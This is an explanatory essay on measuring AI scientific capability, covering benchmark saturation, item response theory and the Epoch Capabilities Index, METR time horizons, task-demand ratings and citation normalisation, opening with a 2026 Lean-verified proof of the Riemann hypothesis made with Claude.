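# Building a measurable scale of AI scientific capability beyond benchmark accuracy

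## What the scale is for and why test scores are not enough

A capability scale for AI in science assigns numbers or ranks to AI systems according to the research they can do. Its main users are forecasters, who have to judge how much science AI will produce in the coming years. To extend a trend, they need a record of past capability in which the values mean the same thing from year to year. Most of them have used scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A system's score is the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks worked well enough while AI systems failed most of the questions and produced no research of their own.

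By late 2026 AI systems were producing first-rate research. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

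Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. In November 2025 Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, showed a median date of December 2059. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and at about 2035 just before the announcement, though many forecasters don't update their old predictions and the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. The choice of question is partly at fault, because a famous problem gives no measure of progress until somebody solves it and is of no use afterwards. Better questions have answers that can change a little every month: how much research AI systems can do, in which fields, at what cost, and how fast each of these is changing.

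### Capability, contribution and impact

Discussions of AI in science often conflate capability, contribution and impact. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, including how much human help it gets and how much money it may spend. Contribution is what the system has added to knowledge so far. Impact is what other people have done with that contribution.

The Riemann proof shows how the three differ. As evidence of capability, it establishes that Claude and an expert number theorist could prove the hypothesis together. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and steering the work towards the right setting, then writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody knows how far Claude would have got with a weaker partner or alone. The contribution is a theorem, and people already disagree about who deserves credit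 for it. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits Claude, while the Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge without mentioning any AI system.

The proof has had little impact so far. Theorems that mathematicians had proved on the assumption that the Riemann Hypothesis is true now hold outright. But as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks establish the statement without explaining the proof, and Alpöge put the written versions at more than 250,000 pages. Few people can build on the new ideas until somebody makes sense of those pages. Citation counts, the usual measure of impact, would be close to zero at this stage, because references from later research take years to accumulate. Citations also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few papers receive much of the total,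 so the average paper is a poor guide to what a field has achieved.

Forecasters can't say which of two achievements shows greater AI capability without a rule for weighing the number of results, their importance and the amount of human help. Torres cites a comparison from *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of guided work with Claude, which led to one theorem, and 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI's results rank higher by number and by the share of the work that the AI did unaided, but Alpöge's ranks far higher by fame because of its connection to the Riemann hypothesis.

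Contribution can also change when capability does not. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a collection of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026 and 25% did so in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research. Mathematicians may have gained access to better tools, learned to use the ones they had, or become more willing to acknowledge using them, so the sixfold rise does not establish that AI became six times better at mathematics.

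Even careful forecasting questions mix the three. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems including the Riemann hypothesis. It requires that the AI work independently, which is a condition on capability, and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which depends on editors and referees. With 17 forecasters, the median answer was December 2035. Alpöge's proof, which a mathematician guided and released as code, has met neither condition. A forecaster could therefore be right about this question but badly wrong about what AI would do in mathematics.

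### Scale types, reliability and validity

A forecaster who has decided to measure capability must next choose what kind of number to use, because different kinds allow different arithmetic operations.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of items. If a referee ranks three manuscripts, the ranks don't show whether the first beat the second narrowly or by a wide margin. Significance tiers, the ordered classes into which experts may sort results by importance, are ordinal. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. Ten years between publication dates is the same length of time anywhere in the calendar, but the ratio of 2020 to 2010 means nothing because the year zero is a convention. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples have meaning too. A proof that took a mathematician forty hours took twice as long as one that took twenty.

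Percent correct is a ratio scale for counting right answers, but as a measure of ability it supports little more than ranking. A system that scores 80% has given twice as many right answers as one that scores 40%, but it does not necessarily have twice the ability. Nor is the step from 40% to 60% necessarily as large as the step from 60% to 80%. Anyone who fits a trend line to these scores to track ability assumes that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability, and whether progress appears to speed up or slow down can depend on that assumption.

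Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, as when two referees independently give a manuscript the same grade. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026) reported that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten research mathematics questions in First Proof "basically right". The uncertainty between six and seven is worth ten percentage points, and that excludes any change in score from using a different ten questions.

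Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. The number of papers a scientist publishes is easy to count reliably, but it is a weak measure of how good the papers are. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) illustrates this gap between reliability and validity in AI. The benchmark gives a model the research question of a recent materials science paper and asks it to predict the findings. A second model, GPT-5, grades the prediction against the paper's conclusions. To test the grader, Lew, Cao and Buehler gave it claims drawn from larger and larger portions of the original paper and confirmed that the grade rose accordingly. This is good evidence that the grade tracks agreement with the paper, but it does not show whether predicting a published result is the same skill as discovering something.

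A ceiling is the point above which a scale can no longer distinguish between better systems. For example, a qualifying exam that every doctoral student passes cannot distinguish future prizewinners from students who are only competent.

### Where percent correct falls short

AI models can reach a benchmark's ceiling within a few years. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared in November 2023, against 70% for human experts. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the test "clearly saturated".

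Another 53-point gain was impossible, since only eight points remained. The upper bound also distorts comparisons between earlier and later gains. A model that halved GPT-4's failures would have climbed from 39% to about 70%, while a model that halves GPT-5.2's failures climbs from 92% to 96%. The proportional improvement is the same, but on a chart the first gain looks large and the second looks like almost no progress. Statisticians can partly correct this distortion with latent ability models, which estimate an unobserved ability from the pattern of passes and failures, but they cannot recover information from a test that every system passes.

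A second weakness is that the score depends on the mix of questions. OpenAI published its GPQA figures when it introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark with two parts. The first has short questions in the style of the international science olympiads, and the second has multi-step tasks that a scientist with a doctorate might meet in research. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the first part but 25% on the second, even though it beat the experts by 22 points on GPQA's graduate-level questions. A test with nine olympiad questions for every research task would give it 72%, and the reverse mix would give it 30%.

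GPQA is not an unusual case. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. The index equals 1 when the leading models are level and falls towards 0 as they separate. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high and means that the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached that level, and even among those less than two years old, 43% did. The index can be high either because AI has mastered a test or because the leading models are stuck at a similar low score, so the 29 are best understood as tests that no longer separate the leading models.

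Sometimes the test questions themselves are wrong. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians, divided into four tiers of difficulty. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of the original 350. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the ranking of models stayed much the same, but every score went up.

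The correction makes it harder to extend a trend in scores. Before it, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported a best score of 50%, for GPT-5.4 Pro. After it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers. Some of the difference comes from a better model and some from corrections to the benchmark, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. The errors may also have misled people about what AI could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the day, but some of the remaining questions may have been faulty rather than hard.

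Scores on the corrected version are now close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set. Tier 4 has 43 problems, so a better model could solve only about one more.

### What a better scale needs

At a minimum, a scale should rank systems so that a higher-ranked system can do more research than a lower-ranked one. Rankings are fairly robust; the FrontierMath rankings, for example, stayed the same after the correction. But a single ranking may not hold across all fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and Astra also set the record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A scale may need to rank systems field by field and combine the rankings only for a stated purpose.

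The scale also needs a unit that means something outside the test. A four-point gain on GPQA does not translate into any amount of science. An anchor gives a point on the scale its meaning by tying it to something external to the AI system, such as the output of a human researcher or a problem whose importance experts have rated.

Test scores also have a ceiling. Epoch AI says that benchmarks have traditionally used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours, and argues that designers must now give up at least one of these features. It did so itself in September 2026 with a set of 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. Nobody needs to know the answers in advance. But the score still cannot go above 68, and a lasting scale must be able to add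 new, harder problems without changing what the old scores mean.

Scores should be comparable across fields as well as years. In ProjectionBench, scores for predictions about bioactive materials papers clustered near the top of the range, while those for mechanical materials papers varied widely, even though the models and the grader were the same. The difference may come from how predictable the papers were, so equal scores in two fields do not necessarily reflect equal ability.

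Every measurement should be reported with an estimate of its error. For a percentage score, the textbook formula for the standard error, which Akhtar and colleagues adapt, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the 43 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, with a standard error of about five points, and 87% on the 295 problems in the easier tiers, with a standard error of about two. The one-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The formula covers only the error from which questions happened to be on the test. Faulty answer keys and inconsistent graders can add more.

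Resistance to gaming is the hardest property to secure. The standard defence is to keep the questions secret, but Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, though they had only four private ones to examine. Test builders may also have a stake in the results. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When it built FrontierScience, it discarded some tasks that its own internal models had solved, and it acknowledged that this probably biased the test against those models. Measuring real discoveries instead of test answers removes the answer key that a model could memorise, but it lets a developer announce the problems its system solved and omit the ones it failed.

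## Choosing a unit

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the test, so researchers have looked for units that still apply when the questions change. One is latent ability, which statisticians estimate from passes and failures. Another is the time a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system can complete. A newer approach rates each task on the abilities it demands and describes each AI system by a profile of scores.

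### Latent ability

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty lie on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of success is 50%. The slope, a, sets how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by exp(a), which is about 2.7 when a is 1. Chess ratings use almost the same equation, with an opponent's strength in place of the difficulty.

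The formula can compare AI models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them through shared benchmarks. Suppose Model A took an easy and a medium benchmark, Model B took the medium and a hard one, and Model C took only the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives every benchmark a slope of 1 and treats a model's score as its probability of passing a typical question.

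| | Easy (difficulty 0) | Medium (difficulty 2) | Hard (difficulty 4) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | 5% (predicted) | 1 |
| Model B | 95% (predicted) | 73% | 27% | 3 |
| Model C | 98% (predicted) | 88% (predicted) | 50% | 4 |

We set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0. Model A scored 73% on it, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and puts the model one unit above the benchmark, so its ability is 1. Model A scored 27% on the medium benchmark, which puts it one unit below, so the medium difficulty is 2. Model B scored 73% on the medium benchmark, which gives it an ability of 3, and 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that difficulty at 4. Model C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4. Models A and C have no test in common, and we can place C three units above A only because B shares a test with each of them.

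The zero point and the unit are both arbitrary. If we had set the easy benchmark to 100 instead of 0, every ability and difficulty would be 100 higher, but the gaps between them and all the predicted scores would stay the same. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing the slopes by ten would also leave the predictions unchanged. Latent ability is therefore an interval scale at best, and it makes no sense to call one model twice as able as another.

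Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, after leaving out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They did not use release dates or computing power in the fit, so the upward trend they found comes from the scores alone.

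On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as a single question because results for individual questions were often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

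Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 20% to 80% correct corresponds to about 13 index points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same rise corresponds to about 35 points, nearly three times as many.

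In September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, two points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and four behind GPT-6 Astra. On October 23, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166, level with Fable 5.1, and had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing first place. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index by the time of Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

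Fable 5.1 had thus gained two points between September and October. Epoch AI warns that such shifts can happen because it fits all the values together, so new results for some models can move the values of others. Two points is also small compared with the statistical uncertainty. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro stood at 154 (interval about 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 at 152 (about 149 to 157), according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Forecasters should save a copy of the whole index each time they use it, because a trend that mixes values from different months may reflect changes in the fit as well as changes in AI.

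It is harder to settle whether equal gaps on the index are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. An online essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the spacing comes from the assumed curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well but would space the models differently. The essay accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, and finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and a simple ranking of the models. But a forecaster needs the spacing as well as the order to tell whether progress is speeding up.

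### Human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Most people find "tasks that take an engineer five hours" easier to picture than "an index value of 150".

To find a time horizon, METR first times people doing the tasks. The original tasks came from software engineering and AI research and ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. METR recruited people with relevant expertise and paid them extra for speed or success. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs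 eight, the task counts as four hours long.

METR then runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the item response formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues had to estimate it from the scores. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. If a is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, because its odds of success are 12 to 3.

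METR calculates its error bars by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page on the trend. METR refits the curve to each new sample and takes a 95% interval from the resulting horizons.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and called the forecast much too conservative.

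The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling. Long tasks are the main difficulty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but only from 14 to 31 out of 228. Opus 4.6 was also close to the ceiling of the task set. Cotra adds that nobody has timed a person on many of the long tasks, so their human times are guesses.

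*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new task set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

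Time is a ratio scale, but a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as able. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability directly, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. The essay suggests that human working time grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so each doubling of the horizon may be a roughly equal step in ability. Forecasters can predict how long a task AI will be able to complete without settling this question, but they need to settle it before calling the growth of ability exponential.

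The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers, who already knew its code, were about ten times faster than outside testers at maintaining it. If the engineers were the reference group, the same tasks would be about a tenth as long, and a model's horizon on those tasks would shrink accordingly.

This unit cannot measure research with no known completion time. The Riemann hypothesis has been unsolved for 167 years, but that is calendar time, and we do not know how many mathematicians have worked on it or for how many hours. Even when someone solves a problem, their hours leave out the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. METR's rule of averaging only the successful times has the same omission, which does little harm when most people finish but badly understates the difficulty when almost nobody does. We also cannot assume that more hours would have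 been enough. There may be no finite answer to the essay's question of how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

Research also requires judgement, and long time horizons on checkable tasks are weak evidence of it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designers of evaluations have to decide what is worth measuring, much as scientists decide which questions to study, so these results matter more for a scale of scientific capability than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks would.

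### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Both units show AI progress speeding up in 2024, and forecasters who trust the change will extend the steeper trend. To look for such changes, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the abilities of the leading models. They let the computer choose the date of the bend and report an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method usually detected a doubling in the speed of every model's progress within two or three months.

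The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method then reports that it has, the forecaster should raise the estimate only to about 23%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate.

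In the real data, the bend came in April 2024. Progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Epoch AI also reports that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. It notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

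Two measures that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they don't share the same error. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the benchmark-based measure and METR's may both make steady progress look like an acceleration as models move from one kind of test to another. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks did. METR's task set has a similar change, from a collection of very short software tasks to a collection of longer ones.

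In one of the essay's checks, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. A model's measured ability should not fall because it did better, so a single curve evidently does not suit both short and long tasks. The essay calls the case for a false acceleration far from conclusive, and it cites only one benchmark, WeirdML, as showing no acceleration, which is too little to settle the matter. A forecaster could test the claim by repeating the fit on tests of similar sharpness, with the same mix of subjects before and after 2024.

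### Rating what tasks demand

Time horizons and latent ability both treat difficulty as one quantity. ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides it into 18 demands, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each demand has a written rubric with levels from 0 upwards, and a language model rates each question on every rubric. Zhou and colleagues then plot a system's success rate against the level of each demand. They define the system's ability on that demand as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

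ADeLe's separate scales make failures easier to explain. Suppose half of all models fail each of two chemistry questions, one because it needs an obscure fact and the other because it needs a long calculation. On a single scale, the questions have the same difficulty. ADeLe rates the first high on knowledge and the second high on reasoning, so we can predict which models will pass which question. Its levels also have written definitions that don't depend on which models took the test, whereas values on Epoch AI's index can change whenever it adds new results.

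Rubrics work less well for open problems. A grader can rate the demands of an exam question by looking at what a solution involves. For an unsolved problem, nobody yet knows whether the solution is a short trick or a new theory, so the grader has to guess. Estimating how long a human would take to solve the problem requires the same guess.

### One number or a profile

The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one ability value predicts most scores fairly accurately. Ho and colleagues' predictions explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks for which they had more than 40 results. Their ability values also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to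 roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

Some of this correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages. Nearly everything about AI models improved between 2022 and 2025, so scores on any two benchmarks from those years tend to rise together, even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together in children, but height doesn't predict vocabulary among adults. A high correlation across several years of models therefore leaves open whether one number can separate the best models of a single month, which is usually the comparison of most interest.

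Among the best models, differences between fields are as large as differences between models. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a wider gap than the four points between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index. Some differences between fields persist across generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software than their overall score would predict, though the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

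These field scores can't show which field is advancing faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each field's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If AI improved twice as fast in mathematics as in software, the two sets of scores would still rise at the same overall pace. Forecasters who want a separate trend for each field will need other data.

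In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested a profile directly by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. The four, derived from the benchmark scores, were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The lab then compared how well the four-ability and one-ability versions predicted scores that had been removed from the data. The four-ability version did better by about 1,000 points on the lab's measure of fit, with an error of about 33. Part of the gain may come from the human test-takers in the data, who find some puzzles easy that are hard for models, but the margin is too large to be due to chance.

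The lab needed extra assumptions to achieve that gain. It had scores for only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and at first repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The best models had probably passed the average person at abstract puzzles in the other six runs, but not in those four. A profile with 18 entries would need far more data still, unless ratings of the tasks can provide the information missing from the scores.

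Research consists of different kinds of work, which is a further reason to prefer a profile. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, separates systems that make predictions from systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their ideas. King's main example of the first kind is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins, but people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s, worked in a far narrower field but chose its own experiments, carried them out and interpreted the results. It would be hard to say which was the better scientist, and neither could be rated on Epoch AI's index, which requires scores on at least four benchmarks.

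Besides ranking systems field by field, a scale of scientific capability should have separate scores for the main kinds of research work, such as choosing a question, finding an answer and judging whether the answer is right. The list should be short and fixed in advance so that each score is based on enough data. A single number needs much less data and is good enough for tracking general progress in language models over several years, but it hides too much about scientific capability. Anyone who needs an overall figure can calculate one from the separate scores with published weights.

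### Tasks that nobody has done before

Even a good profile has the limits of the tests it is built from. In the four-ability study, the best models beat every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. The lab itself warns that this result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. Similarly, in Hong's test at Epoch AI, six models, including the two at the top of the index, attempted real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

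A new discovery doesn't fit into the item response formula either. If every system has failed on a problem, the data show that its difficulty is above the ability of the best system so far, but not by how much. Once a system solves the problem, we can place its difficulty between the abilities of the last system that failed and the first that succeeded. That helps to rank systems afterwards, but not to predict when a problem will be solved.

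Difficulty is also different from importance. A problem that took a specialist a month might be a puzzle that interests no one else or the missing step in a major theory, and a scale based on human time would rate both the same. Forecasters can't tell the two apart from any pattern of passes and failures. To place new research on a scale, they need a measure from outside the tests, such as how much other researchers use a result, how rarely people produce one like it, or how much experts think it matters.

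## Using citations and other impact measures as anchors

Citations are the most common measure of how other researchers have used a piece of work. They come from outside the AI system, and databases already hold them for tens of millions of human papers. A forecaster could therefore say, for example, that an AI system's papers are cited as often as a typical mathematician's, which is more informative than a test score.

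### Making citation counts comparable

Raw citation counts are not comparable across fields or between papers of different ages. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that papers from 1999 averaged 38.67 citations in developmental biology but only 5.97 in mathematics. In haematology, the average was 41 citations for papers from 1990, 31 for those from 1999 and 16 for those from 2004.

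The usual correction is to divide a paper's citation count, c, by c0, the average count for all papers from the same field and year. Both counts cover a fixed window, such as the ten years after publication, so that every paper has had the same time to collect citations. A c/c0 of 1 is average, and a c/c0 of 2 is twice the average.

Suppose a mathematics paper from 1999 has 20 citations and a developmental biology paper from the same year has 100. The mathematics paper has a c/c0 of 20/5.97, or about 3.4, and the biology paper has 100/38.67, or about 2.6. The mathematics paper did better relative to its field, despite having fewer citations. Radicchi and colleagues warn that the paper with the higher ratio isn't necessarily more important. A paper can stand out in a narrow specialty and still matter less to science than a lower-scoring paper in a highly competitive field.

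The alternative is a percentile, the share of papers from the same field and year with fewer citations. On the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted to their data, the mathematics paper is in roughly the top 5% of its field and the biology paper in the top 8%. Percentiles are ordinal, so they rank papers without showing how far apart they are. The ratio c/c0 does show this, but a few very highly cited papers can raise the average in the denominator. And c/c0 is a ratio scale only for citations, not for importance.

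Dividing by the average makes fields comparable only if the ratios are spread out in the same way in each field. Radicchi and colleagues found that the ratios followed the same lognormal curve (their logarithms formed a bell curve) in all 14 fields they examined. They also pooled the papers and ranked them. In a fair ranking, about 20% of each field's papers should be in the overall top 20%. The fields' shares had a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points when they ranked papers by raw citations, and 1.15 points when they ranked them by c/c0. Chance alone would produce 1.09 points.

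Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked 184 fields with a ten-year window in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and found that the pattern held less well. Across all fields, a paper needed a c/c0 above 2.36 to reach the top 10%. If the curve were universal, about 10% of the papers in every field would pass that mark. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, whereas chance would put only about 13 fields outside that range. The share was 7% in crystallography and 14% in the materials science of paper and wood.

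Most of the fields with unusually high shares were in engineering, materials science and the social sciences, where citations are scarce. The average petroleum engineering paper had 1.65 citations after ten years, so four citations were enough to pass the mark. About two-thirds of the papers in that field had none. Radicchi and colleagues had left out uncited papers, which explains part of the disagreement. When Waltman and colleagues did the same, the number of exceptions fell to 23 of 176 fields, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

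Ranking papers by percentile within each field would remove these differences, because every field would have exactly a tenth of its papers in the top tenth. Waltman and colleagues argue that this could be a mistake. Some fields may really have a few hugely influential papers and many minor ones, and forcing every field into the same distribution would give the influential papers too little credit. Citation data can't settle whether they are right without a separate measure of how much each field's papers matter.

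A more basic difficulty is assigning AI results to a field. Both studies did this for papers by using the journal that published them, but Alpöge released the Riemann proof as code, not in a journal. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare it with all of mathematics or only with number theory, and the two fields have different averages.

### How long citations take to arrive

A ten-year window is too long for most forecasts, so researchers have tried to predict a paper's eventual citations from its first few years. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built the best-known model from three assumptions. Papers with many citations attract more because they are more visible. Interest in any paper eventually fades. And papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how new and important other researchers find them. Together these give the number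 of citations t years after publication:

c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

Here m is the average number of references in a paper, which they set to 30, and λ is the paper's fitness relative to others. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. The values of μ and σ determine how soon the citations come and how long they continue. In the long run Φ reaches 1, so the final number of citations is

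m(exp(λ) − 1)

In the model, a paper with a fitness of 1 ends up with about 52 citations, and a paper with a fitness of 3 with about 573. The fitter paper also takes longer to reach its total. When Φ is one half, it has 18% of its final citations, while the other paper has 38%. The model implies that early counts understate the impact of the most important papers more than that of other papers.

Wang, Song and Barabási tested the model on papers from the 1960s in the *Physical Review* journals. They estimated each paper's three values from its first five years of citations and predicted a range for its total citations after 30 years. The real total was within the range for 93.5% of the papers. But a range can contain the real total just because it is wide, so this figure doesn't measure how close the central predictions were.

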